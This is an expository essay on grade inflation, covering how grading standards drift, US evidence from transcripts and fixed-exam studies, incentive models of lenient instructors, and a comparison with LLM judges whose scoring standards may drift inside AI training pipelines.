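# Grade inflation as a precedent for drifting evaluation standards

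## What a grading standard is and how it can move without a mistake

Grade inflation is the award of higher grades over time for work of the same quality. Researchers report it in schools and universities in many countries, and a Harvard report complained as early as 1894 that instructors gave A's and B's too readily. It is an unusual failure of measurement because grades as a whole can clearly have risen even when nobody can identify which particular grades were wrong. This matters beyond education because AI developers now use AI systems to grade the work of other AI systems, and they use those grades to decide how the systems should change.

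In *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*, Claybaugh (2025), the college's dean of undergraduate education, writes that grades should motivate students to work, show them what they have mastered, and distinguish the strongest for prizes and graduate schools. For at least the last two purposes, a reader must be able to tell from the grade roughly how good the work was.

### A grade as a cut-off

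A grading standard is the rule, written or unwritten, that turns a level of performance into a grade. In its simplest form, it is a cut-off, where work at or above some level earns an A and work below it does not. *Degrading the Grade* (Morrill, 2026), an economic model of how instructors grade, writes this as g = 1 − F(τ), where τ is the cut-off, F(τ) is the share of students who perform below it, and g is the share who get an A. If g goes up, either τ has fallen or the distribution of performance has changed, and nobody can tell which from g alone.

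Few instructors have a number for τ. Harvard's guidelines reserve the A for work of "exceptional quality", and instructors have to decide how good work must be to count as exceptional. The wording can stay the same for decades while their threshold moves.

### What can raise the average grade

Students may have learned more. In that case, an honest grader should give higher grades on average, and holding down the share of A's would change the standard.

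Average grades can also rise because the mix of students or courses changes. A university will give more A's if it admits stronger students or if its students move toward departments that grade generously. Suppose one department gives A's to 50% of its students and another to 16%. If enrolment shifts from an even split to three quarters in the generous department, the overall share of A's rises from 33% to about 42%, even though neither department has changed its cut-offs. Hernández-Julián and Looney (2016), in *Measuring inflation in grades*, used methods from price statistics to separate such effects at a large public university between 1982 and 2001. About a quarter of the rise in average grades came from students choosing easier-grading departments, and another quarter from better students, as measured by things like admission test scores. They call the remainder, less than half of the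 rise, inflation, but it also includes the effects of anything they could not observe.

A lower cut-off is inflation in the plain sense. The same essay that earned a B now earns an A.

A change in what instructors count is harder to classify. *Grade inflation in introductory physics* (2018) compared grades from supervised exams with grades that also included homework and other out-of-class assignments, which made up 20 to 50% of the total. Over four years, including the assignments raised about a quarter of all grades. Claybaugh describes a similar change at Harvard, where many instructors replaced big exams with frequent small assignments, and some then found that these rewarded effort better than they measured mastery. The material can also change. *Introductory Astronomy as a Measure of Grade Inflation* (2010) attributes higher grades to students doing better on lighter content under an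 unchanged grading standard.

Whether this last group counts as inflation depends on what "quality" is supposed to mean. If a physics grade should certify only knowledge of physics, then credit for handing in homework inflates it. But grades have never measured knowledge alone. In *Assessments in Education*, a survey of the economics literature, Sievertsen (2022) reports that school grades reflect personality as well as cognitive skill, while standardized tests reflect mostly cognitive skill, and that this may partly explain why grades predict later wages and health better than IQ does. A shift toward rewarding effort changes what an A certifies, and some employers might even prefer the change, but they would still need to know about it.

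Inflation in this sense is a change in the standard over time, which people often confuse with a low standard. Tyner and Gershenson (2020), in *Conceptualizing Grade Inflation*, call this change "dynamic" inflation and distinguish it from "static" inflation, where grades overstate performance at a single point in time. For instance, 36% of North Carolina students who got a B in Algebra I failed to reach proficiency on the state's end-of-course exam. That is a reason to worry about the B, but on its own it is not evidence that a B ever meant more. Tyner and Gershenson also call inflation "differential" when the link between grades and performance varies by type of school or student.

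### The same scripts under a falling cut-off

Suppose a course's exam is equally hard every year, its students get neither better nor worse, and their scores always follow a normal distribution with mean 75 and standard deviation 10. Over three generations of graders, the cut-off for an A falls from 85 to 80 to 75, and the next grade down is a B.

| Cut-off for an A | Share of A's | Average score of the A students | A script scoring 82 | A script scoring 77 |
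| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 16% | 90 | B | B |
| 80 | 31% | 86 | A | B |
| 75 | 50% | 83 | A | A |

Two graders in the same generation agree on every script because they share a cut-off. An auditor who checks a hundred A's from the last generation against that generation's standard will confirm all of them. High agreement between graders is the usual evidence that grading is sound, but it shows only that they apply the same standard, not where that standard is set.

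The rising share of A's doesn't show that the standard moved either. If the cut-off had stayed at 85 while the average score climbed from 75 to 80 to 85, the shares would have been the same 16, 31 and 50%. To tell a falling cut-off from rising scores, the last generation of graders has to regrade a bundle of scripts from the first. If the cut-off has fallen from 85 to 75, every script between those scores, about a third of the bundle, will go from a B to an A.

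Drift without identifiable error is a change of standard in which every grade is defensible by the standard of its own day, so checking single grades finds nothing wrong. Audits usually look for other faults, in which some grade was wrong by the standard in force when the grader gave it. A grader may add up the marks wrongly, which a second reader will catch. A biased grader marks some students down for who they are, which a comparison with anonymous marking can reveal. A fraudulent grader gives a grade that he or she knows to be false.

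*Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why checking individual grades misses the drift. It treats an institution's standard as the set of performances the institution is willing to reward with a high grade, and inflation as a widening of that set beyond what society would want. An auditor who checks whether a given script belongs to the institution's set is checking the wrong thing, because the dispute is about where the set's boundary should be. The student and the institution may both like the wider set, in which case neither has a reason to complain.

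Morrill doubts that a rising average is a distortion in itself, because employers can get used to new grades just as consumers get used to new prices. On this view, grades stop working as a signal when the same grade means different things at the same time, as when instructors grade two sections of one course to different standards. The argument is strong, but it assumes that employers know the current cut-off, which nobody in the example has written down. An employer comparing a graduate from the first generation with one from the last would have to discover the change alone.

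Grades also differ from prices in that they can rise only until everyone has the best one, as Sievertsen points out. Grade compression is the bunching of grades near the top of the scale, so that they distinguish less between students. Some economists would use this term in place of "inflation", but grades can also bunch at A without any inflation, if every student masters the material. And in the example, inflation at first makes an A more informative about the class as a whole. The chance that two students picked at random fall on different sides of the cut-off is 2g(1 − g), where g is the share of A's. This chance rises from about 27% to 50% as the share of A's goes from 16% to 50%, then falls back to about 27% when the share reaches 84%. But the best students lose out from the start, since the cut-off of 75 no longer separates a script at 95 from one at 76.

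### Outside references

Regrading the old bundle works because the scripts have not changed. An unchanged exam or a fixed set of answers can likewise serve as an outside reference, which is a measure that stays the same when the graders' standards shift.

Testing organisations routinely regrade old scripts. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a study from the American testing organisation ETS, describes this practice, known as trend scoring. Raters score a selection of responses from an earlier occasion, and analysts compare the new scores with the old ones. This comparison can mislead if the selection holds equal numbers from every score level, because it then contains unusually many top scripts, some of which owe their mark to a generous first reading. A second reading will lower those marks even if the standard has not moved. Donoghue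 and Sgammato therefore take scripts with the same original score and compare the new scores with those that a second rater gave on the earlier occasion. In their simulations, this method detected drift effectively and the usual one did not. They add that the same issue arises when an automated scoring engine replaces human raters, or a new engine replaces an old one.

The alternative is to measure new students with an old test. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, has done so since 2017 with a short test in English and maths, built from questions like those in the GCSE, the national exam that students take at 16. More than 13,500 students sat it in 2026. According to Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026), the share performing at grade 7 or above in maths rose from 19.9% in 2017 to 23.9% in 2026. Ofqual's *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026) calls this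 "a genuine improvement in what students know, understand and can do". The regulator told exam boards to set the upper grade boundaries in maths lower than they otherwise would have. This kept the standard the same, and more students got high grades without any inflation.

In English, the share of students at grade 4 or above fell from 69.9% to 66.1%, a statistically significant drop, but Ofqual left the grades alone because it did not yet see a sustained trend. The test has no consequences for students, which protects it from lenient grading but gives them less reason to try. Students reported trying less hard than those who took it in 2017, which by Ofqual's modelling may explain part of the fall.

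### Language models as judges

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI system that underlies chatbots. An LLM judge is one that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems, which people would otherwise have to do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, lists the common formats. Developers may give the judge one answer to rate from 1 to 10, or two answers to choose between. They may also supply a reference answer, which helps when the judge may lack the relevant facts. A rating is an absolute verdict and involves a cut-off once someone decides that 8, for example, is good enough, whereas choosing the better of two answers is a comparative verdict and needs no cut-off.

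The scores matter more once developers train on them. A score then acts as a reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes tasks, another answers them, and a judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, which the answering model is trained to raise. For tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended writing, the judge's score is the only definition of a good answer available in training. Optimization pressure is the general term for systematic change to what is being judged, or to the judge, in whatever direction raises the score.

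An evaluator pipeline is a chain in which judges' scores train or select AI systems, and sometimes the next judges. *ImageRSI* (2026) describes one for generating pictures. The judge stays fixed while the system works on a task, and between rounds the developers turn the records of that work into training data for later versions of the judge. The outputs that one judge accepted can therefore shape how the next one scores. Chu and colleagues also retrain their judge every round, but they keep its own rankings out of the training data because training on them risks reinforcing the judge's biases. Instead, they use pairs of answers, which they rank by how each answer was produced. For example, they assume, reasonably, that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one the model gave in a single attempt.

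LLM judges can also be checked against an outside reference. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) observes that companies monitoring an AI product with an LLM judge assume the judge's standard is fixed, although its supplier can change the model without notice. Li has the current judge regularly rescore a frozen set of answers that people have already scored. Changes in the product don't affect those answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones shifts, the judge has changed. The method caught a silent switch to a different version of the judge in all 60 test runs. Because the frozen set contains only old cases, the method would miss the kind of drift that *PromptOps* (2026) describes, in which the judge stays the same but users start sending different cases and its verdicts diverge from what people intended.

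Most teachers and professors take grading seriously, yet their standards have moved for decades, often without a mistake that a colleague could have pointed to. Standards may also move in pipelines where a model's scores shape the systems it scores and sometimes the model that will do the scoring next. The comparison is loose in places. Drift should be easier to detect in these pipelines because developers can store an old judge and run it again on new work, which nobody can do with a professor from 1985. But drift may also be more likely, because training can adjust a system thousands of times in whatever direction raises its scores, and universities do not do this to students.

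## How far grades have risen, and how we know learning did not keep pace

Researchers rarely have old student work to regrade, so most work on grade inflation starts from transcripts, which show only the grades. Stuart Rojstaczer, a former Duke University professor, and Christopher Healy of Furman University compiled the longest American series. The University of Washington's *Grade Inflation* reproduces their figures for more than 200 four-year colleges, where A's made up about 15% of all letter grades in 1960, 31% in 1988 and 43% by around 2009. The share of B's held roughly steady, so A's replaced C's and lower grades. Hot Air's *The rise of the "gentleman’s A" and the GPA arms race* (2016) reports a later update with more than 400 schools, in which the share of A's was 15% in 1940, the same as in 1960, and reached 45% in 2013.

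Average grades have risen too, though not smoothly. Americans usually express them as a grade point average (GPA), in which an A counts as 4, a B as 3 and so on. According to FlowingData's *Undergraduate grade inflation* (2011), the average college GPA was about 2.35 in the 1930s and 2.52 in the 1950s. It climbed quickly in the 1960s, paused in the 1970s, and has risen by 0.10 to 0.15 points per decade since the 1980s. *Grading in American Colleges and Universities* (Rojstaczer and Healy, 2010) puts the rise since the 1960s at roughly 0.1 points per decade, or half a letter grade in fifty years.

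The pause in the 1970s suggests that whatever pushes grades up can weaken. Community colleges, which mostly offer two-year degrees, are another exception to the rise. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation continues in US colleges* reports that their grades seem to have peaked, with A's making up a little over 36% of grades and falling slightly.

Harvard is an extreme case. Claybaugh reports that A's rose from 24% of all grades there in 2005 to 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. In most courses, grades rose slowly in the early 2010s and faster in the late 2010s, jumped in the year of remote teaching, and then levelled off. There are slight signs of a reversal, since 251 students finished their first year with a 4.0 in 2025, down from 286 the year before.

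High school grades have risen faster than college grades. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Easy A's, Less Pay*, put the national rise since the mid-1980s at 0.48 points in high school and 0.35 in college. ACT (2024) gives figures for students who take the two main college admissions tests. Among those who took the SAT, the share with an A average grew from 38.9% in 1998 to 47.0% in 2016. Among those who took the ACT, it grew from 40.3% in 2010 to 54.9% in 2021. (These are shares of students, whereas the college figures above are shares of grades.)

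To tell how much of this rise came from a lower cut-off, researchers need an outside reference.

### Students with the same test scores

One approach is to compare students from different years who did equally well on a standardized test. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues did this with records from the Los Angeles school district, where students took state tests in maths and English every year up to grade 11. The district's mean GPA rose from 2.25 to 2.45 between the 2004 and 2013 cohorts. Among students who scored within a tenth of a standard deviation of the average on one of the tests, mean GPA rose by 0.23 points. If better scores had driven the overall rise, the rise in this group should have been smaller.

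A possible weakness is that students are average only relative to other students. If the researchers recalculated the average each year and the whole district had learned more, an average scorer in 2013 would know more than one in 2004 and deserve some of the extra 0.23 points. This is less of a worry for students more than three standard deviations above the mean. The researchers argue that these students' achievement is unlikely to have improved much, yet their grades rose by 0.34 points. Average grades in Maryland followed a very similar trend between 2013 and 2023.

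These comparisons assume that the test stayed equally hard and that it covers what the grades are meant to measure. The second assumption is usually more doubtful, because many teachers also give credit for things like effort and participation. This is less of a problem in Los Angeles than in most places, because teachers there gave separate marks for effort and cooperation and so had less reason to count them in the academic grade.

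ACT, the nonprofit that runs the test of the same name, has made similar comparisons with millions of students. The average high school GPA of its test takers rose from 3.17 in 2010 to 3.36 in 2021 (ACT, 2022), while their test scores fell (Education Week, 2022). Recent A students also scored lower than A students a decade earlier, according to The Hechinger Report. A falling cut-off would produce this pattern, because the students who newly qualify for an A pull down the group's average. If students had become weaker under an unchanged cut-off, there would have been fewer A's.

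In ACT's newest study, *High School Grade Inflation and Academically Discrepant College Readiness Indicators* (2026), Sanchez compares the graduating class of 2014 with each later class up to 2024. In simplified form, the model is:

GPA = a + b × (student's ACT score) + c × (school's average score) + d × (later class) + adjustments for missing grades

The measure d is the difference in GPA between two classes for students with the same score at comparable schools. It stayed within 0.02 points of zero up to the class of 2017. It then reached 0.09 for the class of 2020 and 0.12 for the class of 2021, when many schools had adopted "no harm" grading because of the pandemic, and was still 0.10 for the class of 2024.

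Among students who reported their grades to ACT, at the schools Sanchez could compare over time, the average GPA rose from 3.23 to 3.41 between the classes of 2015 and 2024, while the average ACT score barely changed (21.3 and 21.2 on a 36-point scale). This rise in grades without any gain in scores is evidence of inflation, but weaker evidence than a rise in grades during a large fall in scores. The raw averages do show a large fall, with ACT scores down from 21.0 to 19.3 as GPA rose from 3.22 to 3.40, but they describe different groups of students. The average score includes students who did not report their grades, whose share grew from 15% to 42%, and the average GPA can't include them.

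Other results also depend on how the missing grades are handled. Sanchez counted the students whose standing in grades was more than one standard deviation above their standing in test scores. Among students who reported grades, this share fell from 11.1% to 7.1%. When Sanchez filled in the missing grades with statistical estimates, it rose from about 9% to 28%. Sanchez prefers the second result and may be right, but it depends heavily on the estimated grades.

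ACT also has an interest in finding grade inflation, because colleges that distrust grades have more use for its test, so its headlines should be read with care. But its estimate of 0.10 points is modest, and economists without that interest found more than twice as much inflation in Los Angeles, although over different years.

Grades can also be checked against what students do next. *How Has the Predictive Validity of HSGPA and ACT Composite Score ... Changed* (Sanchez, 2024) used high school GPA to predict how many credit hours students would complete in their first year of college. The predicted number fell between 2018 and 2022, while predictions from ACT scores stayed stable. If the pandemic had simply made the first year harder, both predictions should have fallen. A lower grading standard in high schools would explain why only the GPA prediction did.

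### Students with the same score on the same exam

A general test like the ACT covers only part of what any one course teaches. The course's own exam, unchanged from year to year, would be a better reference. In *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?*, Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022) found a college that came close to having such an exam.

They originally asked why more American students were finishing college. The six-year graduation rate had risen from 52.0% for students who entered in 1991 to 59.7% for those who entered in 2010, although most things that help students graduate had stagnated or got worse. They began with two national surveys of students due to finish high school in 1992 and in 2004. The later group started college with slightly weaker maths scores, yet their first-year GPA averaged 2.65, compared with 2.44 for the earlier group. Adjusting for maths scores, family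 background and type of college widened the gap from 0.21 to about 0.3 points, because students with weaker preparation should have had lower grades.

The surveys could not show whether students were learning more in college. Denning, Eide and colleagues therefore used records from nine large public universities, and then from a public liberal arts college where all first-year students take required courses with common final exams.

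| Students | What the comparison holds fixed | Rise in grades per year of entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine public universities, 1990–2000 | Nothing | 0.019 |
| Nine public universities, 1990–2000 | Background, SAT scores, university, major, first-semester courses | 0.014 |
| Liberal arts college, all first-year courses, 2001–2012 | Nothing | 0.025 |
| Liberal arts college, all first-year courses, 2001–2012 | Course, background, final exam score | 0.021 |
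| Liberal arts college, two required science courses, 2001–2012 | Course, background, same score on the identical exam | 0.060 |

The last row is the strongest evidence. The researchers compared twelve years of final exams in two science courses, question by question, and found that in each course nine of the twelve exams were identical to one from another year. Machines or teams of instructors marked the exams, so an individual instructor had little room to mark them generously. Among students who got the same score on the same exam in different years, those who entered a year later got course grades 0.06 points higher on average. Over ten years this adds up to 0.6 points, most of the way from a B to an A-.

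The exam counted for only 20 to 26% of the course grade, so the comparison depends on the assumption that students who did equally well on the final did equally well in the rest of the course. Later students may have improved at the coursework but not at the final, but this seems unlikely for an exam that covers the whole course. Reused exam papers could also have leaked, but leaks would probably hide inflation rather than create it. Later students who had seen the questions would know less than their exam scores suggested, so an honest grader would have given them lower marks for everything else than earlier students with the same scores.

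The size of the effect is harder to generalize, because it comes from two courses at one college and is several times the rate in that college's first-year courses as a whole. The figure for all first-year courses also has a weakness. Most of those exams were not identical from year to year, so the researchers had to ask faculty whether the difficulty had changed. None of those who replied thought the exams had become harder, but 42% did not know or gave no clear answer.

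Rising first-year GPAs statistically accounted for 3.57 points of the 3.77-percentage-point rise in college completion between the two national surveys. Denning, Eide and colleagues warn against reading this as a clean causal estimate. Still, one obvious mechanism is that many colleges dismiss students whose GPA falls below about 2.0, and fewer students now fall below that cutoff.

### What else could explain the rise

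Better-prepared students explain part of the rise at some universities, including the one Hernández-Julián and Looney studied. At the nine public universities Denning, Eide and colleagues studied, the yearly rise was about a quarter smaller when they compared students with equal SAT scores. Comparing students in the same courses did not reduce it further, although a shift toward easier-grading departments had contributed to the rise in Hernández-Julián and Looney's study. This may be because Denning, Eide and colleagues looked only at first-year grades, and first-year students have had less time to find the lenient departments.

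Better student preparation explains the rise in grades less well for the country as a whole. One selective university can recruit stronger students from another, but universities can't all do so at once. The maths and reading scores of American 17-year-olds had hardly changed since the 1970s, as Denning, Eide and colleagues point out, while a growing share of them went to college. The average new college student was therefore probably somewhat weaker than before.

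Better teaching could raise grades by helping students learn more, and this would be hard to detect in most of these data. The comparison on identical exams tests this explanation directly, because students who had learned more should have scored higher on the final. Elsewhere the evidence against it is indirect. College students' study time fell between 1961 and 2003, and spending on instruction per student did not rise between the two national surveys, so teaching would have had to improve enough to make up for both. Denning, Eide and colleagues accept that more learning could explain part of the rise at other colleges.

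High school courses may also have become easier. The Hechinger Report raises this possibility for maths, the subject in which ACT found that grades rose fastest. If so, students may have mastered what they were taught, but their higher grades would still count as inflation in a comparison with ACT scores.

Perhaps the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss is that teachers now give more weight to qualities that tests miss, such as effort and participation, which Sanchez (2022) acknowledges are part of high school grades. Grades would then rise among students with equal test scores even if no teacher had become more lenient about maths or English. But perseverance and good work habits should also help students in college. If grades had begun to capture these qualities better, they should also have become better predictors of first-year results, and ACT's evidence suggests they have become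 worse.

There is also evidence that Harvard students are working harder. They reported spending 6.30 hours a week outside class on each course in spring 2025, up from 5.55 hours in spring 2015, and more of them now take five or more courses at a time. Many professors don't believe that students are working more. In a survey by the student newspaper, 69% of responding faculty agreed that students do not sufficiently prioritize their coursework. The students and professors could both be partly right, since longer hours need not produce better work. Claybaugh describes students struggling with readings that students completed easily ten years ago, and such students might need more time to learn the same amount.

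The share of A's at Harvard rose from 24% in 2005 to 60.2% in 2025. This may be the most striking rise in the American record, but others have been better tested. Claybaugh cites no fixed exam that would compare how much students learned in those two years. The case for inflation at Harvard rests mostly on the judgment of the faculty, nearly all of whom expressed serious concern about grading. Their judgment is notable because they gave the grades, but it can't show how much of the rise students earned.

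Some researchers have found no grade inflation. Denning, Eide and colleagues cite one such study, by Pattison, Grodsky and Muller in 2013. College grades changed little between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, so a comparison that starts and ends in that period would find little inflation. The evidence that standards fell is considerably stronger for the 1990s and 2000s. The strongest evidence comes from studies that used an identical exam, but those studies cover the fewest courses.

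### When the work changes and the standard may not have

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, grades can also rise because students hand in better work that they did not do themselves. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, looked for this in about 507,000 grades from 319 courses at a large, selective public university in Texas, using every autumn semester from 2018 to 2025. The syllabuses for autumn 2022 predate ChatGPT. Chirikov used them to work out what share of each course's required tasks was writing or coding, which AI does well, and estimated:

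share of A's = course effect + year effect + β × (after 2022) × (share of writing and coding tasks)

The course effect captures lasting differences between courses, and the year effect captures anything that changed grades in all courses. β then measures how much more grades rose after 2022 in courses where AI could do more of the work. Before ChatGPT, grade trends in these courses did not differ significantly from those in the others.

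Chirikov's estimate of β is 13 percentage points, which compares a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks with a course that has none. Such tasks made up 24% of the tasks in the average course, which implies a rise of about 3 points. The average share of A's across all 319 courses rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025. Most of the extra A's seem to have replaced A-'s and B+'s. As a check, Chirikov repeated the analysis with oral presentations, where AI helps less, and found no effect.

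AI might also have helped students learn, or stronger students might have moved into these courses. In either case, grades should have risen whether a course relied on homework or on supervised exams. In courses where homework counted for less than the median 30% of the grade, the estimated effect was about 2 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Where homework counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger. Learning gains alone would not easily explain that difference, though this is an inference from the pattern across courses, because Chirikov had only final grades and no separate exam scores.

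AI can't account for much of the longer record, since Harvard's grades had already risen steeply and begun to level off before ChatGPT appeared. Although Chirikov calls the effect grade inflation, the instructors may not have changed their standards. In that case, they would give essays from 2019 the same grades now as they did then. Only a supervised exam would show that the students had not improved as much as their essays.

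## Why graders who know the standard depart from it

Many instructors who give high grades do not believe the work deserves them. In 2025, Harvard surveyed directors of undergraduate studies and teachers of large introductory courses. According to Claybaugh, about half said they could not award the grades students had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. So some grades are wrong by the instructor's own standard, but an outsider can't tell which ones, because the instructor's opinion of the work doesn't appear on the transcript.

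Economists usually explain this by incentives. An instructor may know what an A should require and still gain something by giving more of them.

### What an instructor gains from leniency

Students rate their courses at the end of term, and universities use the ratings when they decide whom to promote or rehire. Harvard faculty could opt out of these evaluations, now called the Q, until 2008, when they voted to make them compulsory. Graduate students who teach, and others without permanent posts, fear that low Q scores will hurt their job prospects, and tenure-track faculty fear for their chances of tenure. Harvard College (2023) listed worries about evaluations and enrolment among the pressures that faculty said were distorting their grading.

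Enrolment can give instructors a reason to grade leniently, because students choose courses partly by the grades they expect. At Harvard, a well-attended course guarantees teaching work for graduate students and may help a department win new posts. Ratings may affect enrolment too, since students consult past ratings when they choose classes (Vatan and Xue 2020, Harvard Open Data Project). But more students mean more work, so some instructors would rather have fewer. Morrill cites research at the University of Kentucky that found professors raised grades when demand for their courses was low and lowered them when it was high.

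Complaints push grades up, because a student whose grade is too low may ask for a review, but one whose grade is too high will probably keep quiet. Suppose an instructor marks 5% of scripts a grade too high and 5% a grade too low, and half of the students with low marks get them corrected. The errors no longer cancel, and the average rises even though the instructor never meant to be lenient. *Grade Inflation under the Threat of Students' Nuisance* (Franz, 2007) shows that the threat of complaints can have the same effect, using a game-theoretic model of students who pester professors for better grades. In this model, students are more likely to study little and pester if the professor is lenient, so giving in may encourage more pestering.

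Leniency can also save effort. The hard part of grading is judging work near the cut-off, and an instructor who gives nearly everyone an A rarely has to do it. Giving almost no A's saves the same effort but presumably leads to more complaints.

### One instructor's choice of standard

Morrill combines most of these pressures in a model of instructors who teach sections of the same course to similar students. Everyone knows the optimal share of A's, which Morrill sets at one half for convenience. An instructor who gives a share g of A's gets a payoff of

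U(g) = −(μ/2)(g − 1/2)² + bg − θg(1 − g)

The first term is the discomfort of departing from the optimum, and μ is larger for a more conscientious instructor. The last term is the effort of grading, which is greatest when the class splits evenly between A's and other grades. In between, b is the instructor's private pull towards leniency:

b = α − δγ

Here α is the weight the instructor puts on evaluations, δ is how strongly enrolment responds to leniency, and γ is how much the instructor dislikes each extra student. If γ is negative, the instructor wants a bigger class. The pull b can therefore be positive or negative, depending on whether good evaluations matter more to the instructor than a small class.

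To find the best choice of g, set the slope of U to zero. Giving slightly more A's brings a gain of b. It also brings a cost of λ(g − 1/2), where λ = μ − 2θ is what Morrill calls net restraint, or conscientiousness minus twice the cost of grading. The two balance at

g = 1/2 + b/λ

For example, take two instructors with λ = 1. One cares about evaluations and has b = +0.3, so he gives 80% A's. The other dislikes large classes and has b = −0.3, so she gives 20%. Their average is 50%, so a dean who looked only at the average would think the course was graded exactly to the standard.

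Morrill measures the harm to students by the squared distance from the optimum, which splits into two parts:

loss = (κ/2) × [(average g − 1/2)² + variance of g]

The constant κ sets how much a given departure hurts students. The first part is grade inflation and the second is the spread between instructors. This table shows what happens to the two instructors if the pressures on them change:

| Case | First instructor's A's | Second instructor's A's | Average | Inflation part | Variance part |
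| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = +0.3 and −0.3, λ = 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Evaluations matter more to both: b = +0.4 and −0.2, λ = 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Grading costs more effort: b = +0.3 and −0.3, λ = 0.75 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.16 |

In the second case, the average share of A's rises by ten points, but the total loss grows by only a ninth. In the third, both instructors move further from the optimum, but the average doesn't change. Inflation requires more pressure to raise grades than to lower them, as happens if all instructors want good evaluations but only some want small classes. Complaints, which Morrill's payoff leaves out, would increase this imbalance.

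Real sections of one course can differ by about as much as in the example. In spring 2025, 16.7% of students in one section of Principles of Microeconomics at North Carolina State University got A's, compared with 80.5% in another. In the autumn, 41 of the 42 students in one section got A's, and in spring 2026 the share ranged from 21.4% to 79.5% across sections. Some of the gap may reflect different students, since those who choose an online section or an early class may be stronger or weaker than the rest, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

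The gap is weaker evidence that incentives are the cause. Two instructors who honestly disagree about what an A requires would produce the same figures, and Morrill accepts that this would be another source of variance. Only the ratio b/λ can be inferred from the figures, so an instructor under strong pressure looks the same as one who doesn't much care.

Morrill concludes that universities should worry at least as much about variance as about inflation, and favours penalties for straying from the departmental average over publishing grade distributions to students. One practical reason to focus on variance is that anyone with the transcripts can calculate it, whereas calculating inflation requires knowing the optimum. But whether variance is the larger problem depends on how far the average has moved. If the average were 40 points above the optimum, the inflation part of the loss would be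 0.16, larger than the variance part in the first two cases.

### Whether students reward high grades

Student evaluations can push grades up only if students rate lenient graders more highly, or if instructors believe they do. Simply comparing grades and ratings can't settle whether leniency raises ratings, because students who learned more may also earn higher grades and have good reason to praise the teacher.

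The US Air Force Academy is an unusually good place to study what students reward, because it assigns students to professors at random in its core courses and gives everyone in a course the same syllabus and exams. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records of 10,534 students and focused on introductory calculus. They measured how much each professor raised students' results in that course and in the later courses that build on it. They ranked professors on both measures and compared the rankings with student evaluations. The correlation was 0.36 for results in the current course and −0.31 for results in later ones. The professor who ranked last on students' later results had the sixth-best evaluations.

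Students in this study gave better ratings to calculus professors who got them higher scores at the time, even though those professors tended to leave them worse prepared. The study is sometimes cited as evidence that lenient grading improves ratings, but it can't show that directly, because the professors graded exams together, each marking one question for all the students, so none of them could be generous to their own class. Since professors saw the exam in advance, some may have taught closely to it. An instructor elsewhere who also controls the grades can produce high scores more easily, by grading leniently.

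Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Italy, which also assigned students to teachers at random. Teachers whose students did better in later courses got worse evaluations. The difference between the best and worst teachers was about 43% of a standard deviation in later performance, so students were giving lower ratings to valuable teaching. Braga and colleagues suggest that students rate how much they enjoyed a course, and found that even the weather affected the ratings. Morrill cites the published 2014 version for the more direct finding that teachers who gave higher grades got better evaluations.

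In *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education*, Warnick, Light and Yim (2025) compared course ratings with grading leniency, using evaluations of about 3,500 instructors at Texas Tech University between 2006 and 2023. They defined leniency as the difference between an instructor's average grades and those of colleagues teaching the same subject at the same level. Instructors with course ratings one standard deviation higher were 0.17 standard deviations more lenient, but only 0.09 standard deviations better at raising students' grades in the following semester and no better at raising their later earnings. The link with leniency was about twice as strong as the link with teaching quality, and Morrill cites a 2026 version of the study in which it was about three times as strong.

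But both links are weak. Differences in leniency accounted for only about 3% of the variation in course ratings. Holloway and Meadows (2011), in *Do high grades lead to high instructor evaluations?*, found that average grades explained at most 6% of the variation in ratings across 401 classes at the University of Michigan, and described this as no correlation. Claybaugh reports that grades only weakly predict Q scores at Harvard, and that workload does not predict them. These results are closer to those from Texas than they appear, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 3% of the variation.

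The benefit to an individual instructor may be smaller still. Warnick and colleagues found that Texas Tech instructors outside the tenure track were 4 percentage points more likely to be teaching there the next year if their evaluations were one standard deviation better. If the whole link between leniency and ratings were causal, grading one standard deviation more leniently would raise an instructor's chance of staying by roughly 0.7 percentage points. Instructors with very bad ratings have more at stake. Those in the bottom 5% were nearly 30% less likely to stay than those in the top 5%, and someone near the bottom might reasonably think that a few more A's were worth giving.

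These correlations could mislead in either direction. Warnick and colleagues did not adjust their measure of leniency for students' backgrounds, so some "lenient" instructors may just have had better students. But if unpopular teachers raise their grades to protect their ratings, many lenient graders will have mediocre ratings, and leniency will look less useful than it is. At Harvard, most grades are already A's, so there is little variation in grading for Q scores to correlate with. We also can't infer from a weak correlation among mostly lenient courses what would happen to an instructor who gave 20% A's.

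### Why a belief is enough

Harvard's faculty nonetheless believe that their grades and the work they assign determine their Q scores. Even if they are wrong, the incentive account still works, because instructors grade according to what they expect. Suppose every instructor in Morrill's model wrongly believed that leniency affected evaluations, and b rose by 0.1 as a result. With λ = 1, the share of A's would rise by ten points in every section.

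Experience may not correct the belief that stricter grading lowers evaluations. Instructors who have always graded leniently never see how stricter grading would affect their scores, and those who become stricter see one new set of scores, which could have changed for many reasons. Fox News reports that after the share of A's at Harvard fell from 60.2% in the 2024–25 academic year to 53.4% in the autumn of 2025, some instructors told Claybaugh that their Q scores had gone down. Claybaugh told them not to worry. Some scores would have fallen that term anyway, but an instructor who had just given fewer A's would naturally suspect that the grades were the cause.

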